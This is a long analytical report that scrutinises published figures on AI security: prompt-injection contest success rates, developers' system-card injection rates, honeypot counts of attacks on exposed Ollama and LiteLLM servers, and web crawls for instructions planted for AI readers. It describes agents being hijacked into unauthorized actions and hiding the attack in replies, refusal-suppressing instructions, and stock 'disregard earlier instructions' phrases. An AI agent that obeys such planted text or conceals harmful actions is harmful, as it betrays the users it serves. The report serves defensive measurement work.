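Participants could try an attack and see the result before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 different tries and 67,634 submissions. 8,648 of the submissions succeeded, which is 3.2% of tries but 12.8% of submissions. These rates are very close to the 3.4% and 12.7% from the earlier contest, so the 12.7% probably also counts only submissions.

The most and least robust models differed more on one measure than on the other:

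| | Success per try | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often per try as attacks on Claude, but participants broke Gemini in fewer than three times as many scenarios. Claude received about 12,000 tries, or 324 per scenario. If every try had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken Claude in about 80% of the scenarios. They broke it in only 35%, or 13 scenarios, so the successes must have been concentrated where Claude was weaker than its average. The 0.5% average is therefore little reassurance to a company whose application resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

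The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the success rates, by a different factor for each model. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of tries, and its reply concealed the attack in about 53% of those cases. Claude's reply did so in only 24% of cases, so its final rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of tries. Counting harmful actions alone, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable as Claude, compared with 17 times when concealment is also required. The stricter definition is reasonable for studying concealment, but an unauthorized transfer still harms the customer if the agent mentions it.

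Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design. To guard against favouritism, Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Several of Anthropic's competitors also took part, and staff of the UK and US government institutes are among the co-authors.

Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, lists Gray Swan's prompt-injection arena and a public bug bounty among the outside tests in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

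### Pangea's one in ten

Pangea, a company that sells guardrails for AI applications, ran its own contest in March 2025 with a $10,000 prize. More than 800 players tried to get a chatbot to reveal secret phrases in three virtual "rooms" with 11 levels. The best-known result is that about one attempt in ten beat the basic guardrails, which were instructions in the system prompt. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the successes and failures for each level, so readers can check the claim:

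| Levels | Defences | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Instructions in the system prompt | 20,913 | 2,184 | 10.4% |
| 4 | The same | 9,647 | 489 | 5.1% |
| 5 | The same | 77,984 | 305 | 0.4% |
| 6 | Instructions plus filters on inputs and outputs | 11,229 | 62 | 0.6% |
| 7–9 | The same | 70,060 | 54 | 0.08% |
| 10 | The same, with only "yes" or "no" as answers | 17,848 | 0 | 0% |
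| 11 | Instructions, filters and a detector for prompt injection | 32,069 | 1 | 0.003% |

"One in ten" is right for the first three levels, but the success rate was 2.7% of attempts across all five levels that relied on the system prompt, and 1.3% across the whole contest. Pangea also gives an average of 7% for the first room, but this is an unweighted mean of the five levels' rates, so the 4,520 attempts at level 3 count as much as the 77,984 at level 5.

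An "attempt" here is a chat session, which ends when the player closes it or gets the phrase. Players sent 329,937 prompts in about 240,000 sessions. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that one in ten attempts bypassed basic guardrails and that the contest generated nearly 330,000 attempts. Multiplying those figures gives about 33,000 successes, but there were only 3,095. Pangea encouraged the confusion by putting "300,000+ Prompt Injection Attempts" in the full title of its announcement, *Pangea Unveils Definitive Study on GenAI Vulnerabilities* (Gamble, 2025).

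Two rules of the game also affected the success rates. Players could repeat a level they had already beaten to improve their score. Only 491 players beat any level in the first room, but level 1 has 985 successes, so at least half of those were repeats. Shorter prompts also earned more points, which encouraged players to try one-word attacks that usually failed. Counting players instead of attempts avoids both problems. About 61% of players beat at least one level in the first room, and 19% beat all five.

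Pangea concludes that each new class of defence made attacks more than ten times harder, which is also an argument for buying its products. The averages for the three rooms fit this conclusion, but the individual levels fit it less well. Level 6, the first with filters, had a slightly higher success rate than level 5. Success had already fallen from 12% at level 3 to 0.4% at level 5 without filters, perhaps because the instructions were better written. However, the results probably understate the filters' effect, because the 108 players who faced them had all escaped the first room. Weaker players would presumably have done worse.

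Only one person beat level 11, a professional tester who spent two days on it. That is a success rate of 0.003% per attempt, about 1% per player among the 86 who reached the level, and 100% per application, since only one was tested.

### Old attacks, new attacks and repeats

Contest attackers invent new attacks as they go, while many laboratory tests replay a fixed list. In hijacking tests that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025, newly written attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The tests used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank.

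Testers from the US and UK institutes developed the new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and measured their success on other office tasks, so the 81% isn't just the result of fitting the attacks to the tasks used for testing. The attacks also worked in the other three environments. Since the model was the same throughout, tests using the old attacks had greatly understated how vulnerable it was.

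Repeating each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate, but that average combines five tasks of differing severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The theft had a low success rate, while getting the agent to run a malicious program often worked. The tests covered a single model from October 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but testing a new model with old attacks can also give misleading results.

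Dziemian and colleagues show one reason for this. After their contest, they replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, even if a determined attacker could break it. Zou, one of the contest's organisers, argues in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security for this reason. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in that argument, because it offers contests and an automated attacker, but CAISI's result supports it.

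A fixed list of attacks can also give a higher success rate than a contest. Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the best attacks from its 2025 contest for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. A single try with these attacks broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, compared with 1.47% to 6.49% in the contest. The benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, whereas the contest rate includes failed attempts. The fixed list therefore overstates how often an average attempt succeeds, but it may still understate what someone can achieve with new attacks.

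CAISI has since moved towards contests. It helped to analyse the data from the second Gray Swan contest, and its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests for testing models that resist known attacks. The post also mentions an evaluation in which CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US models. In January 2026 CAISI (2026) also asked companies and researchers how they measure and improve the security of agents.

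### Rates in developers' system cards

AI developers now publish prompt-injection rates for new models in their system cards. To interpret such a rate, readers need to know who or what attacked, how many tries the attacker had, what the agent was doing, and whether extra safeguards were on. The table lists these conditions next to the results. "Not given" means the press accounts of the card omit the detail.

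| Model | Attacks | Environment | Tries | Safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Tools | 1 / 10 / 100 | Not given | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Not given | Screen control | 1 / 200 | Off | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Not given | Screen control | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's adaptive attacker | Coding | 1 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% |
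| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | General | 15 | Not given | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same benchmark | General | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | The same benchmark | General | 15 | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same benchmark | General | 1 / 15 | Not given | 3.1% / 20.0% |

The last four rows can be compared because they use the same benchmark and allow the same number of tries. They come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On this benchmark, attackers succeeded less often with 15 tries against Opus 5 than with one try against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded more often than attacks on Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 tries, so a product's users need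 to know which version it runs on.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two rates also show why a developer should measure the success rate over repeated tries instead of calculating it from the rate per try. If every try had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the rate within 15 tries would be 38%, nearly twice the measured 20%. The measured rate is evidently lower because some scenarios are much harder than others.

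VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that in the coding test of Opus 4.8, safeguards stopped about 70% of the single attempts that would otherwise have worked. It reports that when Opus 4.6 controlled a screen, safeguards reduced success within 200 tries only from 78.6% to 57.1%. This doesn't show that the newer safeguards are better, because the environment and the number of tries also changed.

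Not all the figures in the table can be compared directly. Attackers succeeded within ten tries in 33.6% of cases against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and within 15 tries in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5. The first figure apparently comes from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark and the second from a later benchmark for indirect injection, so the drop may not mean that the newer model is more resistant. The coding results are also hard to compare. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while single attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7% of the time. The newer model may be more vulnerable in coding tasks, or it may have faced a better attacker.

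The most striking claim for Opus 5 is an attack success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat had reported a rate of 31% for Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments before safeguards. The two figures may not be comparable, because The Decoder doesn't mention whether safeguards were on for Opus 5. If they were, they could account for much of the change. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. The result is strong evidence of improvement in those scenarios, but weaker evidence about other kinds of websites and attacks.

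Developers can also learn from the contests that supply the attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating company the full record of attacks on its own models to help make them more robust. A company that trains on these records should do better against similar attacks in a benchmark, but the improvement may not extend to new kinds of attack. Nothing published shows that such training explains Opus 5's score, and Anthropic's competitors in the contest received the same kind of data about their own models.

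The measured success rate also depends on the judge. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark for indirect prompt injection, reports that a language model judged 19.6% of the attacks successful, while a rule-based check of the same test runs found 15.4%. This gap of 4.2 percentage points is larger than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the table.

### How contest rules change the rate

When failed attempts carry no penalty, attackers experiment more. Their failures lower the success rate per attempt, but they learn from them and eventually break more targets, which raises the success rate per target. If an ordinary application suspended accounts after three suspicious messages, the success rate per attempt might be higher than in a contest, because attackers would send only their best prompts. There would probably still be fewer successful attacks in total.

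Prizes influence which attacks people try. Gray Swan's 2025 contest rewarded the total number of breaks, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to reuse it on every model. Microsoft's contest, which drew 370,724 submissions, gave extra points for levels that few teams had solved (*Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). This sent people towards the hardest targets, where most attempts fail. The same people attacking the same models would probably succeed less often under Microsoft's rules than under Gray Swan's.

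Gray Swan's prize pool of $171,800 was less than $3 per successful attack. A thief who expects to empty a bank account through an agent has more to gain, so could justify far more work on a single target.

A few skilled people can also affect the result. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all of its attacks came from one person. Three other people each produced one of the next three largest families. Without those four people, the success rates might have been noticeably lower, even with 460 other participants.

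Contest attackers often know more than real ones. In the second Gray Swan contest, they could read the conversation before the attack, knew which action they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded. Gray Swan also asked the model providers to switch off their filters. A stranger who sends a malicious email to a company usually doesn't know which assistant will read it, what tools the assistant has, or whether the attack worked. For these reasons, the contest may well overstate how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary application.

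Dziemian and colleagues overstate their result when they call their rates an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work. The participants had only three weeks, most of them were not paid professionals, and the judges rejected harmful actions that the agent failed to conceal. CAISI's tests had already shown that a few experts can quickly find a more effective attack than the best one known.

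Dziemian and colleagues also warn that even a low success rate matters for agents that read thousands of outside messages a day. But the rate applies only to messages that contain an attack. At 0.5%, an agent that reads 5,000 emails a day would be hijacked 25 times a day if every email were malicious, but only once every 40 days if one email in 1,000 were. A contest can't show what share of real emails are malicious, because every participant is there to attack.

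## Decoy servers and newly disclosed flaws: how soon exposed AI software is attacked

Unlike competitions, honeypots (decoy servers) record unsolicited traffic. They have no real customers, so their visitors are mostly attackers, other researchers and programs that catalogue the internet.

Most of the AI decoys imitate software that companies run on their own servers. Ollama, for example, runs open models and has no built-in password protection. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to commercial models and stores the owner's keys for paid access to them. A stranger who finds either one unprotected can use the models at the owner's expense, which security companies call "LLMjacking". *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a count of nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

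### What a decoy can time

A decoy can work without a real model. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes one that answers every request from a stock of prepared replies. It returns a believable list if a visitor asks which models are available, and it records any command a visitor sends without running it. The operating system blocks outgoing connections, so nobody can use the decoy to attack someone else. However, a visitor who asks a question with a checkable answer may notice that no model is there.

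The log of a decoy can time three events:

- the first contact, which is a request of any kind
- the first purposeful probe, which only makes sense if the sender is looking for AI software
- the first working exploit, which makes a vulnerable server do something its owner did not allow.

Exposed AI servers are found quickly, but this is weak evidence that anyone is targeting AI. *LLMjacking* (2026), a blog post, summarises an experiment in which a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer, posed as a powerful AI server. Shodan found it within three hours, but Shodan catalogues devices of all kinds and might have found a new web shop just as fast. The decoy received 113,000 requests in a month, only 23% of which involved its AI functions.

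The best-known figure for purposeful probes comes from Pillar Security, the company behind the 42-second figure. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that one group tested servers two to eight hours "on average" after public scanning activity. This interval is measured from the scan, not from when the server went online. Adding the three hours from the Raspberry Pi experiment gives a rough guess of five to eleven hours from going online to the first test, but this combines results from two different decoys.

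The first working exploit is the hardest event to time. Exploits never work on a decoy like InferD, so researchers have to judge from the recorded text whether they would have worked on a real server. An open Ollama server doesn't require an exploit, because anyone who finds it can use it, so the first misuse may come almost as soon as someone discovers the server.

How long an attack on a decoy takes can also depend partly on the decoy's design. Elzer and colleagues added artificial delays to make their decoy convincing. A visitor who asks it to download a medium-sized model waits 512 seconds, about as long as a real server would need.

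### 91,403 sessions, mostly from two addresses

The most quoted count of attacks on AI decoys comes from GreyNoise, a company that sells data about internet scanning. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" on the company's Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, and describes two campaigns.

The larger one began on 28 December. In eleven days, two internet addresses produced 80,469 sessions, or 88% of the total. Each of more than 73 models was sent a harmless message, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. A reply would show that the model was available, perhaps through a gateway that someone else was paying for. The requests did not exploit any flaw.

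The smaller campaign used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and did try to exploit a flaw. Ollama can download a model from an address the requester supplies. The senders supplied addresses of their own and watched whether the server contacted them, a trick called server-side request forgery. GreyNoise doesn't give the total number of sessions for this campaign, but it counted 1,688 in 48 hours over Christmas.

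The headline therefore depends heavily on the unit of analysis:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 91,403 |
| Sessions without the two busiest addresses | 10,934 |
| Sessions that tried to exploit a flaw | Between 1,688 and 10,934, if they all belong to the smaller campaign |
| Addresses in the two campaigns | 64 |
| Campaigns described | 2 |

GreyNoise attributes the larger campaign, which exploited nothing, to a "professional threat actor". It thinks the smaller one, which tried to exploit a flaw, was probably the work of security researchers or bug hunters. If it is right about both, neither campaign is an example of criminals exploiting a flaw.

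Listing models can still be the first step of an attack. GreyNoise points out that the two addresses had a history of exploiting other software, and argues that 80,000 requests "represent investment". The history is good evidence of bad intent, but the number of requests isn't, because an automated program can send one about every 12 seconds, the average rate here, using very few resources.

GreyNoise doesn't define a session either. Its five most common test messages appeared a total of 88,570 times, more than the 80,469 sessions in the larger campaign. Either some sessions contained several messages, or the message counts include traffic from outside that campaign.

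Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that attackers had been "probing" more than 70 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude. The requests GreyNoise counted named those models but went to GreyNoise's own decoy servers, so they are not evidence of an attack on OpenAI's or Anthropic's services.

A few sources also dominate the traffic to decoys that have nothing to do with AI. GreyNoise Labs (2026), the company's research arm, traced 13 million sessions in 90 days to a single scanning operation in Paris, and nine IP addresses accounted for 96% of them. More than a million of the sessions targeted one flaw in n8n, a workflow automation tool, which is 11 times the total number of sessions on the Ollama decoys.

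OffSeq's *A connection is not an exploit* reports 27 days of results from its decoys, which imitated general internet services. The decoys logged 5.4 million events labelled with a known flaw, but only 3,572 of these, or about one in 1,500, contained an actual exploit. The rest were mostly password guesses and port scans. A large number of "attacks" on a decoy therefore doesn't mean a large number of exploits, though the ratio for AI software may be quite different.

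Counting addresses is an unreliable way to count people, because one person can rent hundreds of addresses and many people can share one through an anonymity network such as Tor. Technical mistakes can also corrupt the count. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that a common way of installing decoys silently replaces every visitor's address with that of the decoy's own network gateway, so the log looks complete but seems to show a single visitor.

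### Telling researchers from criminals

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, saw the same download trick in spring 2026 but reached a different conclusion. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a few dozen requests from three addresses over about three weeks. Zenity acknowledges that researchers often use the same tools, but infers hostile scouting because VirusTotal, a service that collects security warnings, already listed participating addresses as malicious. One of those addresses was also an exit point of the Tor network.

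The Tor address is weak evidence, because its reputation reflects everyone who has used it. Zenity also uses VirusTotal inconsistently. In another post, Zenity Labs says that three visitors call for "increased scrutiny" because their addresses were *not* on VirusTotal's lists. If visitors become more suspicious whether or not VirusTotal flags them, the check can't separate criminals from researchers.

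It is often impossible to tell from a request alone whether the sender intends an attack. A researcher counting vulnerable servers and a criminal compiling a list of targets can send exactly the same message. What they do next would distinguish them, but the decoy won't record a later attack on a real server. Zenity itself describes the download requests as reconnaissance and "not yet exploitation", which is a better description than the "weapon" in its title.

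### Pillar's 35,000 sessions

Pillar Security's decoy study, by Cohen and Fogel, covers December 2025 and January 2026 and reports 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The longer version of the report gives the period as 40 days, which would make the average 875 a day. An average of 972 would fit a period of 36 days. The number of decoys is also unclear, because the short version refers to "honeypots" and the longer one to a single honeypot.

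The name "Operation Bizarre Bazaar" refers to only part of this traffic. According to Cohen and Fogel, someone using the alias "Hecker" ran a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Computers tied to the marketplace tried placeholder passwords on exposed servers, listed the models on them and checked the quality of the models' answers. A separate campaign looked for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to files, databases and other tools. By late January, this second campaign produced 60% of the traffic.

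The total of 35,000 sessions covers both campaigns, but in the questions and answers below its summary, Pillar Security says that the operation itself "captured 35,000 attack sessions". The company gives no separate count for the marketplace.

Pillar's and GreyNoise's studies also overlap. The address that Cohen and Fogel link to the marketplace produced 30,514 of GreyNoise's sessions and is one of two addresses that together produced most of them. The studies support each other in showing that this address was testing AI servers, but they are not independent measurements of how many criminals do so, and adding their totals would count the same operator twice.

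Cohen and Fogel argue that the steady volume "confirms systematic targeting" instead of opportunistic scanning. It can't, because a program that tries every server it finds also produces steady traffic. They later write that requiring a password stops "opportunistic attacks from commercial operations" like this marketplace, and "opportunistic" fits the evidence better. Their best evidence of a criminal business is the marketplace's own website and advertising. They don't report that anyone bought access to the decoy.

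### What succeeded on the decoys

Zenity Labs' decoy servers imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and two other kinds of AI software. Between late February and early June 2026, Zenity counted roughly 60,000 requests checking whether a server was responding, which came from 235 addresses. It also counted about 31,000 requests for a server's list of models, from about 1,000 addresses. One address sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, and another sent about 23,000 greetings. Together, these two addresses sent about 44,000 requests, which probably made up almost three quarters of the 60,000 checks.

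Three other visitors did something more serious with far fewer requests. They connected hacking tools to the decoys in order to use them as free language models:

- One sent the instructions of an automated hacking agent called Strix and directed it at a French auction site. Zenity blocked the attempt.
- Another supplied definitions for 150 hacking tools but named no target.
- The third connected a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress its refusals, and sent only test messages.

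All three got access without exploiting a software flaw, because the decoys were open to anyone or accepted a default key. As far as Zenity reports, none of the three went on to break into anything else. The coding agent's 18 requests would go unnoticed in a count of 91,000, though they are better evidence of misuse than 44,000 greetings.

Wiz, a cloud security company, let attackers get further into its decoys. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) covered in September, describes decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow (a tool for building AI workflows) and several other products. Attackers ran commands on some of them and installed cryptocurrency miners. They searched the memory of the running LiteLLM program for its master key. On Langflow, one attacker hid a miner in a folder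 with a name that a popular coding assistant uses, so that an administrator would be less likely to notice it.

Of the four companies, Wiz has the strongest evidence of what attackers do after getting in, because it shows completed attacks. Its evidence of how often they attack is the weakest, since it doesn't report the number of sessions, addresses or successful attacks. Wiz also doesn't report how long after a decoy went online the first attack succeeded.

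Wiz also reports prompt injection against AI agents, in which the attacker gets an agent to run a command that contacts the attacker's server. Wiz inferred the prompts from the programs that ran on the decoys rather than capturing them, and published a reconstruction of what one probably looked like. An ordinary flaw that lets outsiders run commands could leave similar traces, so this is weaker evidence than a recorded prompt would be.

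The choice of decoy influences which attacks researchers see, so neither the Raspberry Pi nor Wiz's decoys show what the typical attacker wants. *LLMjacking* reports that visitors to the Raspberry Pi never tried to run code on it. They wanted free use of a model, for instance to write erotic novels. Wiz's decoys included software with flaws that let outsiders run code, and attackers used those flaws to do so.

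### University decoys

The closest academic comparison to GreyNoise is the study by Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark. They ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. They have no security product to sell, and they released their code and the data, with identities disguised, so outsiders can check the counts.

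The decoy data are even more uneven than the company figures suggest. Addresses sent an average of about 104 requests, but the median was two or three, depending on the type of decoy. The busiest address sent 63,690 requests to one type, about 22% of all requests.

Two of the decoys gave fixed replies, and two could remember earlier requests and answer simple questions. About the same number of addresses visited each type (1,799 and 1,859), but the fixed-reply decoys received more requests. Elzer and colleagues link this to longer automated retries. A less convincing decoy can record more "attacks", so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean more people are interested in it.

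About 65% of addresses visited only one of the four decoys, and 8% visited all four. If each address were a separate attacker who scanned the entire internet, most would have found all four. Either many scans cover only part of the internet, or operators divide the work among many addresses. Elzer and colleagues report that about 66% of visitors returned to the same decoy, but they count any second request as a return, even one sent a moment after the first.

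They also summarise HIVE-AI, another academic decoy, which recorded 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. The daily totals look remarkably alike:

| Study | Unit | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE-AI | Requests at one site | 834 |
| Elzer and colleagues | Interactions per decoy | 866 |
| Cohen and Fogel | Sessions, over 40 days | 875 |

The agreement is probably a coincidence. A session can contain many requests, HIVE-AI imitated five services at once, and a single busy address can change an average by hundreds. Elzer's decoys count requests from the same address and program as one session until 30 minutes pass without another request. Pillar and GreyNoise don't explain how they define a session, so none of the academic results is a proper check on their figures.

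Hammouchi and Lenzini report a single case and give no rate. Their decoy server received a program designed to steal cloud passwords from three sources, and recorded the program without running it.

### From a flaw's disclosure to its first use

A decoy can also help measure how soon attackers use a newly disclosed flaw. This interval matters to anyone who has to install updates, but its start and end can each be defined in several ways. It could start when a fix appears in the public code, when the developer issues a warning, or when the flaw is listed in the CVE catalogue, which gives publicly known flaws a standard number. It could end with the first scan for the affected software, the first exploit sent to a decoy, or the first break-in at a real company.

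If a developer publishes a fix on Monday, the CVE entry appears on Thursday, and a decoy server records an exploit on Friday, the exploit came four days after the fix but only one day after the CVE entry. Wiz warns that attackers of open-source AI software often work from the fix before the flaw has a CVE number, so the time from CVE entry to exploit can be zero or negative.

The cases from AI software are less exact than the phrase "within a day" suggests:

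| Flaw | Disclosure | Reported attacks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, model download (CVE-2026-5530) | 2026 | GreyNoise: a campaign from October 2025 to January 2026; Zenity: March and April 2026 | Probably negative |
| LiteLLM (CVE-2026-40217) | 2026 | Zenity: "active exploitation" | Possibly under a day |
| LiteLLM, connection test (CVE-2026-42271) | 2026 | Wiz: mining programs installed; on the US government's list since June 2026 | Not given |
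| LiteLLM, request forgery (CVE-2024-6587) | 2024 | Zenity: still under attack in 2026 | Over a year, by Zenity's observations |

In the Ollama case, GreyNoise recorded attempts to misuse the download function in a campaign that began before 2026, but the flaw's number dates from 2026. Zenity treats the two campaigns as the same kind of activity. If they concern the same flaw, attackers or researchers were testing it before it had a number. Measuring from Zenity's first observation on 24 March would give a very different interval.

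The one-day figure comes from Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, which reports attempts to exploit LiteLLM flaws "sometimes within a day of publication". It names two flaws but does not say which one the figure describes. The figure presumably refers to the newer flaw, because the other dates from 2024 and Zenity's published observations begin in February 2026. Zenity does not give the hour of publication or of the attack.

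In the third case, LiteLLM let users test a connection to an outside tool by running a command, but did not check the command. Attackers used the test to install mining programs on Wiz's decoys. Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked a ransomware group to attacks that combine this flaw with another, so the evidence is not limited to decoys. Hammouchi and Lenzini captured the password-stealing program through the same function. They write that it matched no single known flaw at the time, so it may have arrived before the CVE entry or used a variant.

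It is not always clear whether a request is an attempt to exploit a particular flaw. Wiz discovered another LiteLLM flaw, which makes the gateway accept any password, even a single letter. Wiz counts requests with one-letter passwords as exploitation, but Pillar and Zenity both observed that scanners routinely try made-up passwords, so some senders may not have known about the flaw.

These are all weaknesses in ordinary software, such as a missing password check or a command that the server runs without checking it. Once someone has written a working exploit, a program can send it to thousands of servers. The speed of these attacks depends on scanning and automation, not on the model's safety training. A day between disclosure and attack therefore can't be compared with Pillar's 42 seconds for a jailbreak or the seven hours an expert needed to find a universal one.

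### Flaws that nobody attacked

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and companies such as VulnCheck keep similar lists. People often use these lists to measure how quickly attackers act, for example by calculating the share of listed flaws exploited within a day of disclosure. But a flaw is listed only if someone has exploited it and the attack has been detected.

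Suppose developers disclose 1,000 flaws in AI software in one year. Attackers exploit 20 of them within a year of disclosure, ten on the first day and ten later. A report covering only those 20 could truthfully state that attackers exploited half of the flaws within a day. But a company deciding which updates to install tonight needs the share of all disclosed flaws that were exploited within a day, which is ten in 1,000, or 1%.

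Calculating the median from only the 20 listed flaws is the same mistake as timing only the successful attacks. If the other 980 flaws are included as censored cases, the Kaplan–Meier curve is still at 98% at the end of the year, so there is no median time to exploitation.

Lists of exploited flaws also make it look as though attackers exploited recent flaws faster. A flaw disclosed in June 2026 can be on a list that October only if someone exploited it within about four months, while a flaw from 2020 could have been exploited at any time in the past six years. The average delay for listed flaws would therefore be shorter for 2026 than for 2020 even if attackers had not become faster. A fair comparison would follow the flaws from each year for the same length of time after disclosure.

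CISA added the LiteLLM connection-test flaw to its list in June 2026, but it adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it. Measuring the time from disclosure to listing would therefore make attackers look slower than they were.

Decoys can't fully correct for this selection, because researchers decide which flaws to imitate. Hammouchi and Lenzini based many of InferD's fake weaknesses on flaws that attackers had already used. This makes sense for capturing attacks, but it makes the decoy a poor guide to the share of all flaws that attackers use. To estimate that share, researchers would have to choose the flaws before knowing which ones attract attackers, imitate each from the day of disclosure, and report the ones for which no exploit arrived.

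## Web crawls for hidden instructions: how common indirect prompt injection is

An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page doesn't have to contact the AI application that will read it, so decoy servers miss this kind of attack. Researchers instead search huge collections of web pages for sentences addressed to AI systems.

### How a crawl arrives at a count

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and stores copies of them. Most studies of planted instructions use Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. Researchers then take four steps, each of which can raise or lower the count:

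- **Choosing pages.** Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that ask crawlers to stay away. Owners who turn crawlers away may be especially likely to plant messages against AI, so their absence probably lowers the count.
- **Searching for known phrases.** Typical phrases tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions. The search misses unusual wordings, most other languages and text inside images.
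- **Filtering false matches.** Articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. When Google ran a simple phrase search, most of the matches were harmless text of this kind. A lax filter leaves them in, and a strict one throws out real instructions.
- **Sorting by intent.** A request to answer with nonsense could be a prank, a protest against data collection or sabotage, and the text often doesn't show which.

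*Fooling AI Agents*, an article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows how awkward it can be to sort attacks from harmless instructions. It opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. The note is a real instruction to AI agents on a public web page, but it isn't an attack.

### Ten instances per million URLs

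The most thorough count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected known phrases from earlier research and varied the wording to produce a list of 3,963 phrases.

The search found 27,860 matches. The team grouped similar ones and examined the surrounding text to decide whether each was addressed to an AI system or merely quoted or explained. They rejected 57%, which left 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages.

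The paper's headline figure is higher, at 15,387 instances, because it includes results from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices. The team searched these services only for records containing the phrases, so nearly all of the records (3,312 of 3,346) were real instances. Adding records selected this way to the crawl results inflates any estimate of how common hidden instructions are.

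| What is counted | Common Crawl only | With Censys and Shodan |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12,075, or 10 per million URLs | 15,387, or 13 per million URLs |
| Pages | 9,676, or 8 per million URLs | 11,722, or 10 per million URLs |
| Hosts | 285, or 11 per million hosts | 2,042, or 82 per million hosts |

A figure of 12 or 13 per million URLs therefore comes from dividing a total from three sources by the number of URLs in only one of them. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* points out that this mistake matters most for hosts, where it inflates the rate sevenfold. Khodayari and colleagues themselves use only Common Crawl to estimate prevalence.

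The results here also depend on whether one counts instances or hosts. The average affected host in Common Crawl had 42 instances, because an owner can add the same line to every page with a single setting. Job adverts and other contributions from outsiders account for 2,124 instances on 25 hosts, though many different people may have written them. User comments make up less than 2% of instances but appear on 81 of the 285 hosts.

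Khodayari and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. Their phrase list misses instructions that are disguised, implied or written in other languages, and their software doesn't read images. A site can also show a planted instruction only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. Nobody knows how many instructions the estimate misses, so the true rate could be slightly or many times higher.

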